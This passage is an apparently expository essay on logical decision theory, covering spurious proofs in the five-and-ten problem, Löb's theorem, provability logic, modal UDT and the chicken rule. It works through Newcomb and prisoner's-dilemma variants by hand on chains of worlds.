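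Slepnev's post considers a case where the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then best, but the agent may take it because of the same spurious proof. A tester who looked only at the agent's choice would see nothing wrong.

Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about proof length for an agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest and takes the better action as soon as it finds a proof comparing the two. In the simple five-and-ten problem, this agent takes the $10 because the two genuine implications are very easy to prove. If someone replaces U with a program that provably behaves the same but is harder to predict, the genuine proofs get longer, while the spurious ones stay about the same length.

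*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a case where an informal conjecture of Garrabrant's fails. He had conjectured that if PA has a much shorter proof that one statement implies a second than that it implies the second's negation, then the second really would follow from the first. In the example, action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a proof, up to some length n, that action 1 leads to 10. Otherwise it takes action 2.

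PA has a short proof that action 1 leads to 0, although one would say that it would have led to 10, since PA is consistent. The proof starts by assuming that the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent, and the agent's search must have succeeded. PA can verify the successful search, and it follows that PA together with this assumption proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory does that, so PA refutes the assumption. The length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of n.

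The intuitively correct implication, that action 1 leads to 10, has no proof of length n or less, because the agent would find such a proof and take action 1. It has only a longer proof in PA, which traces the agent's computation to show that the agent takes action 2, so the premise is false. So here the counterfactual with the shorter proof is the wrong one. The post gives another reason to trust intuition over the short proof, which is that the proof goes from the agent's action back to the success of its search, although the search causes the action.

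### Which proof comes first

Spurious proofs exist for any agent that halts, since PA eventually proves every implication from an action the agent does not take. They harm the agent only if it acts on one before a genuine proof can override it. Slepnev's 2010 agent, which finishes its search before acting, takes the $10 for the same reason it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that popular accounts of the problem blur this distinction by going from "PA proves P" to "the agent finds a proof of P and acts on it". That inference is invalid for an agent that acts on the first comparison it proves, because it might first find a proof favoring the $10, and it cannot rule this out without assuming consistency. An agent built to look only for a proof of P does make the inference valid, but such an agent is "hard-coded" to take the $5 or nothing, so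 its failure is unsurprising.

The objection is right about the agent that stops at the first comparison, but it does not refute Demski and Garrabrant's argument, because their agent is of neither kind. Their agent searches for many sentences but acts on a proof only if it favors the $5, so no other proof it finds first can end the search. Fallenstein's meliorizer shows that one can arrive at this design without having P in mind.

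Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, had already marked the steps where this matters. His version of the Löb argument twice infers "the agent finds that proof" from "there is a proof", and he notes that this requires substantial knowledge of the search order. For example, the agent has to know that if PA proves that taking the $10 leads to 0, the agent will find that proof before any proof of a different payoff. Without such a condition, the same steps would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

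He then works out exactly which orders lead to which actions for a simplified agent with an oracle, an idealized subroutine that returns "yes" if PA proves a given sentence and "no" otherwise. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to each payoff, and records the first payoff that gets a "yes". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, or the one later in its list if there is a tie.

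For each action the agent can record only two things: the true payoff, or whichever payoff it asks about first. If it records a false payoff, PA must have proved that the agent does not take that action, since PA also proves the true implication. But then PA proves every implication from the action, so the very first question already got a "yes". The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on the first question about each action. With the $10 later in the list, some cases of the five-and-ten problem come out like this:

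| First payoff asked about for the $5 | First payoff asked about for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |

In the top row, if PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it does not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent ends up with $5. In the middle row, the agent records 10 for the $10 whatever else PA proves, so this argument does not apply.

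The bottom row is less obvious, because the agent asks about 0 first for both bills and still does well. PA cannot rule out that it also proves that the agent does not take the $5, since ruling this out would require proving its own consistency. If PA did prove this as well, the agent would record 0 for both bills and the tie would go to the $10. So PA cannot complete the step from "provably does not take the $10" to "does not take the $10".

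These results are theorems about particular agents. No theorem shows that every sensible reasoner is at risk, and the 2010 agent is a counterexample if its limit is large enough. A reply under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* treats the five-and-ten problem as a test for decision algorithms, asking what the agent could be thinking if it takes the $5. According to the reply, the breakdown is "not at all inevitable", and one usually has to change an algorithm on purpose before the test applies. Demski was more worried, because a prover has to search in some order and its designer probably won't consider how that order affects the agent's choice. Both views can be right. An agent that searches exhaustively is at little risk in problems this simple, but exhaustive search takes a lot of computation, and the usual ways to save time are to stop early or to keep a default.

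### Whether the universe alone can force the failure

In Slepnev's example, the malicious part, Q, belongs to the agent. After reading it, orthonormal asked whether an honest prover would be safe. If A lists proofs by length and acts on the first moral argument it finds, could someone rewrite U so that a particular spurious proof always comes first? And if A uses an oracle, could someone write U so that the oracle returns "yes" for the spurious statement but not for the genuine one? Slepnev said he did not know the answer to either question.

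gRR made several attempts at the first question. Let S be the spurious moral argument "A() = 1 → U() = 5, and A() ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". In an early version, U itself searches for a proof of S up to a very large length N. If it finds one and A takes action 1, it pays 5. Otherwise it pays 10 for action 2 and 0 for anything else. The idea was that a proof about action 2 would have to be longer than N, so A would come across S first. Slepnev asked why S should be provable at all. Löb's theorem needs "if S is provable, then S", and that isn't evident from the code, because A might find a different moral argument earlier and act on that.

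gRR then made U falsify every competing argument. If U finds a proof that action a is best and yields u, it returns u − 1 if A takes a, and u + 1 if it doesn't. Such a proof would make the system unsound, gRR reasoned, so U never finds one. From outside that is correct. But the argument has to work inside the proof system, which cannot assume its own soundness, since soundness implies consistency. gRR tried to get around this by cases: either "if S is provable, then S" holds, or the system is inconsistent and proves everything. Slepnev replied that the second case shows only that the system *proves* "if S is provable, then S", which does not make the sentence true. After a few more repairs he suggested that the proof lacked "a compelling internal idea" and that rearranging symbols would not supply one.

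A later version did make S provable. U first completes a search for a proof of S, and if it finds one, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for every other action. S then follows immediately from its own provability, so Löb's theorem applies. But the argument doesn't depend on A. U finds the proof whichever agent is playing, so no agent can get 10, and action 1 is the right choice. gRR noticed this and withdrew the solution.

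The last attempt uses two theories. A searches for proofs in PA, and U searches in PA+1 for a proof that A returns 1. If U finds one, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 otherwise. If it doesn't, it returns 10 for action 2. gRR gave an eleven-line argument that A returns 1. In one line, gRR assumed that if action 1 is strictly best, no other action can also count as best. Slepnev gave a counterexample in which A returns 2 and U returns 0. Then "A() = 1 → U() = 1, and A() ≠ 1 → U() < 1" is true, because its first half has a false premise. The moral argument for action 2 with a utility of 0 is also true. The proof therefore failed because of a vacuous implication, which is what gRR was trying to exploit. gRR did not reply to the objection in the thread. Elsewhere, orthonormal credits gRR with a proof that malicious code in a game can fool a good inference module, but the argument in this thread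 does not establish that.

### What the prose did not specify about the reasoning module

Fallenstein's example with probabilities had already shown that Dai's intuition module could mislead an agent while being almost perfectly truthful. Slepnev concluded from the new example that a UDT agent cannot use just any module that is guaranteed to return valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to an arbitrary action. Requiring the module to reason validly about consequences is therefore not enough. A designer also has to decide which arguments the module looks for, in what order, and when the agent acts on them.

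As Demski observed in the discussion of abramdemski and Garrabrant, people who build theorem provers usually think of the proofs as a fixed collection to search through, with the order affecting only how soon a given proof turns up. But here the prover is part of the program that the theorems are about, so changing the search order changes A, and with it which statements about A are true. Two modules that never make a mistake can therefore lead the agent to different bills, and Dai's wording fits both. By the tests set out earlier, the prose left this choice open. It also made the choice hard to notice, because it suggests that any correct reasoner would do.

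Years later an anonymous reader objected that Slepnev's A is not an updateless agent, since UDT is supposed to choose among counterfactual policies and A never considers any. That is a fair reading of Dai's intention, but it depends entirely on the word "counterfactual", which the informal statement of UDT does not define. Material implication was the researchers' first attempt at a definition.

Another solution is to let the agent reason only about its surroundings and ignore its own code. Demski agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen noted that in a universe like his, where only the action matters, the agent could evaluate each action correctly by calculating the utility that any program taking it would receive. Neither adopted this solution, because the researchers wanted an agent that can discover copies of itself by deduction, as in the version of Newcomb's problem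 where the predictor runs different but equivalent code. Such an agent has to reason about its own output.

If the agent must reason about itself, it has to ask its questions in a safe order. Benson-Tilsen considers a designer who knows the actions and the possible payoffs but not which action leads to which payoff. He proves that only one strategy then guarantees his agent the best available payoff. For every action, the agent must first ask about the highest possible payoff or a fictitious higher one. He compares this to the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action that PA proves it will not take. If PA proved that the agent rejects an action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action, so a misleading proof could no longer make a good action look worse than it is.

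## Modal UDT, defined and computed by hand

Modal UDT checks for proofs in the kind of safe order that Benson-Tilsen described. The agent starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action leads to it. It moves on to the next-best outcome only if PA proves this for none of the actions. Slepnev proposed this agent in 2014 by translating an earlier one, which used a provability oracle, into provability logic. *A primer on provability logic* calls this logic the right tool for the job. With it, anyone can work out on paper what the agent does in a given problem, without guessing which proof a search would reach first.

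### A logic for "provable"

Provability logic (GL, for Gödel and Löb) adds the box to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its axioms:

- every tautology of ordinary propositional logic
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

One may infer B from A and A → B, and one may infer □A once GL proves A. The last axiom is Löb's theorem as a single formula. The formula □A → □□A, one of the three facts used in Löb's proof, follows from these axioms and rules.

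In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that this list is complete. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. GL has no quantifiers, so it cannot express a claim about all numbers or all programs. But a machine can always decide whether GL proves a given formula, which no machine can do for PA.

### Evaluating formulas on a chain of worlds

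We can evaluate closed formulas, which contain no variables, by hand using a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula ⊥ is false at every world, and "and", "or", "not" and "if" work within each world as usual. □A is true at world n if A is true at every world below n. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares this kind of evaluation to using a truth table in propositional logic.

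GL proves a closed formula if the formula is true at every world. The formula is true of the actual natural numbers if it is true at all high enough worlds. Some examples:

| Formula | Meaning | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | PA is inconsistent | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent | false | true | true |
| □□⊥ | PA proves that PA is inconsistent | true | true | false |
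| □¬□⊥ | PA proves that PA is consistent | true | false | false |

No world lies below world 0, so every formula that starts with a box is true there, even □⊥. The second row shows Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The statement that PA is consistent is true, because it holds from world 1 on, but PA does not prove it, because it fails at world 0.

World 0 can be thought of as arithmetic in which PA proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. Because PA is sound, the formulas □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on are all false of the actual natural numbers, whereas at world n only the first n are false. The actual numbers therefore behave like a world above all the numbered ones. The low worlds still affect what PA can prove, because PA cannot prove that any of these formulas is false.

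Stronger theories can rule out some of them. "PA+1 proves A" becomes □(¬□⊥ → A) in GL, and ¬□⊥ fails only at world 0. So PA+1 proves A if A holds at every world from 1 up, and PA+n proves A if A holds at every world from n up.

A calculation like this always ends. A box can change from true to false going up the chain, but never back. If no box in a formula changes between one world and the next, none will change later. A formula with k boxes therefore has its final value by world k.

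### Sentences that refer to themselves

A self-referential sentence p solves an equation of the form p ↔ F(p). The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, while p ↔ p is satisfied by every sentence. But if p occurs in F only inside boxes, there is always a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that these solutions, called fixed points, exist.

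The chain of worlds makes the result easy to see. If p occurs only inside boxes, its value at world n depends only on its values at lower worlds, so working up from world 0 determines every value. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry on a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, applies this method to Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p. At world 0, □p is true, so p is false. At every higher world, □p is false because p is false at world 0, so p is true. These are the values of ¬□⊥ in the table, so PA proves that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

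The solution can always be written without referring to itself. According to Arbital, it is true either at finitely many worlds or at all but finitely many. For example, the formula □□□⊥ ∧ ¬□□⊥ is true only at world 2, and similar formulas pick out each of the other worlds. Combining these formulas, and negating the result if necessary, gives the solution.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used this logic to study programs that read each other's source code before they play. Its FairBot cooperates exactly if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots play, the equation is p ↔ □p. This makes p true at world 0, therefore at world 1, and so on up the chain, so they cooperate. Against a program that always defects, "FairBot cooperates" is equivalent to □⊥, which is true only at world 0, so FairBot defects.

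An earlier approach in game theory looked for fixed points of strategies that respond directly to the opponent's move. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the approach doesn't yield an algorithm. They also prove that the uniqueness result covers arbitrary sentences of arithmetic. If PA proves that two programs satisfy the same equation, and the equation mentions their actions only inside boxes, then PA proves that the programs act alike, even if they differ in programming language or style.

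### Agents, universes and their joint solution

Fallenstein used these results to define what a decision theory and a decision problem are in GL:

- A **modal universe** is a list of closed formulas, one for each outcome from best to worst. GL must prove that exactly one of them is true.
- A **modal agent** is a list of the same kind with one formula for each action.
- A **modal decision problem** is a universe with a slot for an agent. Its formulas contain variables for the actions, inside or outside boxes.
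- A **modal decision theory** is an agent with a slot for a universe. Its formulas contain variables for the outcomes, and these may occur only inside boxes.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains why the last two definitions treat the agent and the universe differently. A universe program can run the agent and use its output, which corresponds to an action variable outside any box. The agent cannot run the universe, because the universe would run the agent again and neither would ever finish. It can only prove things about the universe's code, so outcome variables appear in its definition only inside boxes.

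This restriction also guarantees that a decision theory and a decision problem have exactly one joint solution. At world 0 every boxed formula is true, which fixes the agent's action there, and the action fixes the outcome. At world 1, the agent's boxed formulas depend only on what happened at world 0, so they fix its action, which fixes the outcome. The same two steps work at every higher world, and the fixed-point theorem turns the resulting pattern into closed formulas.

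Without the restriction, the equation might have no solution. For example, an agent might choose one box exactly if the opaque box is empty, while the predictor fills that box exactly if the agent chooses one box. If the agent's formula could refer to the contents directly, the equation would be p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution.

### Modal UDT

In the style of the earlier programs, modal UDT looks like this:

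```
def A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                return a
    return the default action
```

The agent needs answers to only finitely many questions, one for each pair of an action and an outcome, so it needs no limit on proof length. It does need an oracle to answer them. Barasz and colleagues defend a similar idealization for their own agents by citing the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which lets an ordinary program behave the same way if its limit is large enough.

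To turn the program into formulas, we write down when it returns each action. It returns a if, for some u, PA proves "A() = a → U() = u" and the answer to every earlier question was no. It also returns the default action if every answer was no. Outcomes and actions occur only inside boxes, as the definition requires.

Slepnev introduced the idea with an even simpler agent, which either acts or doesn't and wants a single outcome O. Its equation is A ↔ □(A → O), so it acts if and only if PA proves that acting leads to O. If O is the same as A, then A → O is a tautology, so the agent acts and gets O. If O is ¬A, the agent acts at world 0. At world 1 and every higher world it doesn't, because at world 0 it acted without getting O. So in reality it does not act, and again it gets O. Of the four cases Slepnev begins with (O always true, O always false, O the same as A, and O the same as ¬A), the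 agent misses O only when O is always false.

One rule is enough to evaluate the full agent by hand. At world n, the answer to whether a leads to u is yes if the agent got u at every lower world where it took a. This includes the case where it never took a at a lower world, since the implication is then vacuously true.

### A predictor that runs the agent

In the original program for Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs A. The best outcome, $1,000,000, occurs if and only if the agent takes one box, and the other outcome, $1,000, occurs if and only if it takes both.

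Suppose the agent tries two-boxing first. At world 0 every answer is yes, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. At world 1 it asks whether two-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and the answer is no because two-boxing paid $1,000 at world 0. It then asks the same about one-boxing, and the answer is yes, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. It does the same at every higher world, so modal UDT takes one box. If the agent tries one-boxing first, it takes one box at world 0 as well. Adding the impossible outcomes $1,001,000 and $0 to the list changes at most the agent's action at world 1.

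A predictor that runs different code B makes no difference either, as long as PA proves that A and B return the same thing. In GL we can replace any formula with a provably equivalent one, even inside a box, so the two problems have the same solution. They also have the same formulas as the five-and-ten problem, with the $10 in place of the million, so modal UDT takes the $10 too. The formulas don't need to mention the predictor because its prediction always matches the action, which means the outcome can be written in terms of the action alone.

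### A predictor that needs a proof

Now let the predictor fill the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. This looks like a small change, since a good predictor might well work by proof. But the contents of the box now depend on □(A() = "one box") and no longer on the action itself. That gives four possible payoffs:

| | PA proves one-boxing | PA does not prove one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
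| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The top left case cannot occur if PA is sound, because in it the agent takes both boxes even though PA proves that it takes one. But GL does not rule this case out, so it still needs a payoff. That payoff is the highest of the four, so modal UDT checks this case first.

In February 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, used a computer to work on this problem. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, a member of his group, had already written a Haskell program that determines how two modal agents play against each other. Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to it. According to their program, modal UDT takes whatever its default action is. They had earlier proved a different result on a whiteboard. When they rechecked that proof they found a mistake, and the corrected proof agreed with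 the program.

Arbital's *Modal combat* works out a fixed point that is false at worlds 0 and 1 and true at every higher world, but then mislabels it as false.

The tables below come from a hand calculation based on the definitions above, not from the Haskell program. The first is for an agent that uses PA and tries one-boxing before two-boxing. The second column gives the first question whose answer is yes.

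| World | First "yes" | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing → $1,001,000 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing → $1,001,000 | two boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing → $1,001,000 | two boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing → $1,000,000 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and up | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

At world 0 every boxed formula is true. The answer to the agent's first question is therefore yes, and it takes one box. The box is full because PA "proves" one-boxing there. At world 1 the agent can't conclude that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000, because one-boxing paid $1,000,000 at world 0. It can conclude this about two-boxing, because it did not take both boxes at world 0, so it now takes both. The box is still full because the agent took one box at world 0, the only lower world.

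At world 2 the agent takes both boxes again, as it did at world 1, where it got $1,001,000. This time the box is empty, because it is filled only if the agent took one box at every lower world, and at world 1 the agent took both. This rules out two-boxing for $1,001,000 from world 3 on. At world 3 the agent therefore checks whether one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. The only lower world where it took one box is world 0, and it got $1,000,000 there, so it takes one box and finds it empty.

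By world 4, one-boxing has paid $1,000,000 once and nothing once, and two-boxing has paid $1,001,000 once and $1,000 once. Neither action has a constant payoff, so the answer to all eight questions is no and the agent takes its default action. A boxed formula that is false at one world is false at every higher world, so the agent also takes its default at every higher world, and therefore in reality. It gets $1,000 if the default is two-boxing and nothing if the default is one-boxing.

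When the default is two-boxing, the table also gives the agent's closed formula. The agent takes one box exactly if □⊥ ∨ (□□□□⊥ ∧ ¬□□□⊥), which is true only at worlds 0 and 3.

### Changing the order and the theory

Fallenstein and Soares announced their result without mentioning the order of the actions, but the result depends on that order. Here is the same problem for an agent that tries two-boxing first. The predictor uses PA throughout. The agent can use either PA or PA+1 without changing anything up to world 2.

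| World | Agent's theory | First "yes" | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PA or PA+1 | two-boxing → $1,001,000 | two boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | PA or PA+1 | two-boxing → $1,001,000 | two boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 2 | PA or PA+1 | one-boxing → $1,001,000 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 3 and up | PA | one-boxing → $0 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 3 and up | PA+1 | two-boxing → $1,000 | two boxes | empty | $1,000 |

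The agent with PA takes one box because it has proved that one-boxing pays $0. It would prefer $1,000, which two-boxing would pay at every world above 0. But two-boxing paid $1,001,000 at world 0, and PA cannot exclude world 0, so PA does not prove that two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent finds a proof only for the last item on its list, that one-boxing pays $0, so it never uses the default action.

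PA+1 excludes world 0, so an agent that uses it can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,000. The agent checks for this proof before it considers the $0 outcome, so the extra axiom changes its choice from one box to two.

Still stronger theories add nothing new. If one-boxing comes first, an agent with PA+n goes through the same sequence as in the first table, but n worlds later, and ends with its default. The final choices are:

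| First action in the list | Agent's theory | Final action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | PA or any PA+n | default | $0 or $1,000 |
| two-boxing | PA | one box | $0 |
| two-boxing | PA+1 or stronger | two boxes | $1,000 |

All of these agents have the same preferences, use sound theories and follow the same rule. They find the best outcome that some action provably leads to, take the first such action, and fall back on the default if there is no such outcome. Dai's instruction to choose the output with the best consequences fits them all, yet some take one box and others take two. Their choices depend on the order of the actions, the default and the strength of the theory, none of which appear in Dai's prose. In Fallenstein and Soares's code, the user has to supply the theory's strength and the default as inputs, and the order of the actions is the order in which the programmer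 lists them in the data type.

The researchers also attached no meaning to the default. *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses the last action as the default in its first example and the first action in its general definition. Here, the choice of default changes the payoff by $1,000.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version that reduces this arbitrariness. It moves to a stronger theory each time the answer to a question is no, so later searches can rely on the consistency of the theories used in earlier ones. In the present problem, this agent takes both boxes for $1,000 whichever order the questions come in, and it never uses its default.

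But no version gets the million. Suppose PA proved that the agent takes one box. PA would then refute the premise that it takes both, and so would also prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. It would not prove the same of one-boxing, which never pays that much. When the agent checked which action provably leads to the best payoff, it would therefore find only two-boxing. It would take both boxes, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it does not prove that the agent takes one box, and the predictor leaves the box empty. The argument holds for either order, any default and any theory PA+n.

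A program that simply returns "one box" gets the million, because PA can prove from the code what it will do. Modal UDT doesn't get the million, because it checks every action for a proof of the best payoff before it considers any lower payoff. This search order protects it from spurious proofs that the $10 is worthless in the five-and-ten problem, but here it prevents PA from ever proving that the agent will do what the predictor rewards.

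## The chicken rule and the worlds in which the agent acts otherwise

Modal UDT's search order is one defense against spurious proofs. Slepnev and Nesov had published a more direct one in 2011. Their agent first checks whether its theory proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. They called this playing chicken with the universe. It works in Newcomb's problem and in the five-and-ten problem, and it gives "what would happen if I did this" an exact but strange meaning.

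*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* aims to remove the arbitrary limit on proof length in Slepnev's 2010 agent, while keeping the agent from stopping early at a spurious counterfactual, which the paper calls "silly". Slepnev thought the bigger problem was that nobody could say exactly which counterfactuals are silly.

A reader suggested treating "P → Q" as silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Another suggestion was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev thought this would work only if all copies of the agent made the same random choices, which is unrealistic in a prisoner's dilemma.

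### The agent with an oracle

The 2011 agent has an oracle that tells it whether a theory S, for example PA, proves a given sentence:

```
def A():
    for each action a, in a fixed order:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a":              # the chicken rule
            return a
    for each action a:
        look for a u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        if there is no such u, give up
    return the action with the highest u
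```

Nesov recalled that he had stated the rule explicitly that April: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev later posted a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov noticed that the rule gives a much neater result there.

One reader doubted that an oracle can answer questions about programs that call the same oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent asks the oracle only whether a search for a certain proof would ever end. The search does not call the oracle, even though the sentence it tries to prove is about programs that do.

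In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking only the opaque box and action 2 taking both. Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". Both follow from the code of U, regardless of how A is written.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". By Lemma 1, A() = 1 would then imply two different values of U(), so S would prove A() ≠ 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent take an action that S proves it does not take, so S would be unsound. The same argument works for action 2.

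The chicken rule is therefore never triggered. The agent finds that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking two yields 1,000, and it returns 1. A spurious proof cannot mislead the agent, because if one existed, the agent's action would make S unsound.

### What the proof assumes

Slepnev first wrote that a violation of Lemma 2 would make S inconsistent. A reader named Misha corrected this to "unsound", and the difference depends on the order in which the rule checks the actions.

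Suppose S proves that the agent does not take the action it checks first. S can verify that this proof exists, so it can also prove from the agent's code that the agent takes the action, which makes S inconsistent. Now suppose S proves that the agent does not take the action it checks second. The rule makes the agent take that action only if S has not also ruled out the first. S cannot prove that it has not, because that would prove its own consistency. S can conclude only that it is inconsistent, and a consistent but unsound theory can prove this about itself. Slepnev and another participant worked out these cases in the discussion. For two actions and S = PA, the argument therefore needs only the consistency of PA+1, which is a weaker assumption than the soundness of PA.

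The agent cannot follow the argument. By Lemma 2, there are sentences S does not prove, which implies that S is consistent, and S cannot prove its own consistency. S also cannot prove A() = 1. If it did, it would prove A() ≠ 2, and the rule would make the agent take both boxes.

Any theory that proved "the agent takes one box" would be unsound if the agent used it as S. One reader thought this undermined the whole result, but the proof does not have to be in S. When the agent uses PA, the proof can be done in the set theory ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. For an agent that uses ZFC, the proof would need a further assumption, such as the soundness of ZFC.

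Dai's informal statement does not require the agent to be ignorant of its own choice. The 2010 agent was ignorant because it ran out of time before it could learn what it would choose. The 2011 agent can learn anything that S proves, so the chicken rule must prevent S from proving what the agent will do.

### The models in which the agent does something else

Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs logically impossible counterfactuals, which they call "counterpossibles". With the oracle and the chicken rule, counterpossibles are about models of PA.

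A model of PA is a structure in which all the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, and others also contain "nonstandard" numbers that come after all the ordinary ones. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. Since PA does not prove its own consistency, there are models in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. In these models, some nonstandard number satisfies the arithmetical formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1", although it does not encode any proof that anyone could write down.

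So PA proves "A() = a → U() = u" exactly when U returns u in every model in which A returns a. If the agent does not take a in reality, these are all nonstandard models. The numbered worlds of provability logic stand for classes of models, which makes it possible to see what happens there. In Newcomb's problem, if the rule checks one-boxing first, the calculation goes like this:

| World | Why the agent acts | Action | Payoff |
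|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | chicken rule | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | chicken rule | two boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 and up | comparison of utilities | one box | $1,000,000 |

At world 0 PA "proves" everything, so the rule makes the agent take the first action on its list. At world 1 PA "proves" that the agent does not take both boxes, since it did not do so at world 0, so the rule makes it take both. From world 2 on, each action has occurred at a lower world, so the rule no longer applies.

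"If I took both boxes, I would get $1,000" is therefore a statement about world 1, where the agent takes both boxes because there is a "proof" that it won't. The agent's reason doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends only on the action. Nesov at first thought the rule might solve a long-standing problem, because it turns any theory that is true of the actual world into consistent theories of what would follow from each action. He soon found the construction less interesting, because one could get much the same result by replacing A with an equivalent program that S cannot understand. But that requires finding every copy of A in the universe, which is the problem the construction was supposed to solve.

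In 2013 a LessWrong contributor showed that the agent's reasons in these worlds can matter. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma and differ only in the order in which the chicken rule checks their actions. Suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, that mutual cooperation pays 3 each, and that mutual defection pays 1 each:

| World | Agent that checks defecting first | Agent that checks cooperating first | Payoffs |
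|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | defects | cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 and 5 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
| 3 and up | gives up | gives up | none |

By world 3, each agent has received a utility of 5 from defecting at one world and 1 at another. PA therefore doesn't prove any single utility for defecting, and both agents give up. If they use the same order, they make the same move at every world and end up cooperating. The order determines what each agent does at the low worlds, and so what the other can prove about it, even though it was supposed to be a detail of a step that never takes effect.

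### A five-and-ten problem that punishes the rule

Fallenstein built a problem around this oddity. Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays $0. If a₁ and a₂ stand for the two actions, the outcomes are:

- $10: a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- $5: a₂
- $0: a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

In reality, action 1 never pays $0. PA is sound, so if the agent takes action 1, PA has not proved that the agent doesn't take it. A program that simply returns 1 gets $10.

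Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets $5. It has no separate chicken step, but its search order has the same effect. If PA proves that the agent does not take an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent takes that action or one for which it has found such a proof earlier. Here is the calculation when it uses PA and checks action 1 first:

| World | First "yes" | Action | Payoff |
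|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 → $10 | 1 | $0 |
| 1 | action 2 → $10 | 2 | $5 |
| 2 and up | action 2 → $5 | 2 | $5 |

The agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where PA "proves" that it doesn't, so the payoff there is $0. As a result, the agent concludes at every higher world that action 1 is worthless, even though it would get $10 if it took action 1 at any of those worlds.

Fallenstein proved this with Löb's theorem:

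1. Suppose PA proves that action 1 leads to $0, and suppose the agent takes action 1.
2. The search ends at the latest when the agent finds the proof that action 2 leads to $5. So the agent takes action 1 only if PA also proves that action 1 leads to $10 or to $5.
3. PA has then proved two different outcomes for action 1, which means it has proved that the agent does not take it.
4. By the rules of the problem, action 1 therefore pays $0.
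5. So if PA proves that action 1 leads to $0, then it does lead to $0. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

Fallenstein wrote in one place that stronger theories make the same mistake, and in another that the proof covers only PA. Calculating by hand with the chain of worlds settles the matter, and the answer depends on the order of the actions:

| Action checked first | Agent's theory | Final action | Payoff |
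|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA | 2 | $5 |
| 1 | PA+1 or stronger | 1 | $10 |
| 2 | PA or any PA+n | 2 | $5 |

At the lowest world where the agent takes action 1, PA "proves" that it doesn't, because it doesn't at any world below. The payoff there is therefore $0. An agent that checks action 1 first, as in Fallenstein's definition, has its lowest such world at world 0. PA+1 excludes world 0, so it is enough for that agent. The same trouble returns if the problem is changed so that action 1 pays $0 when PA+1 proves that the agent does not take it.

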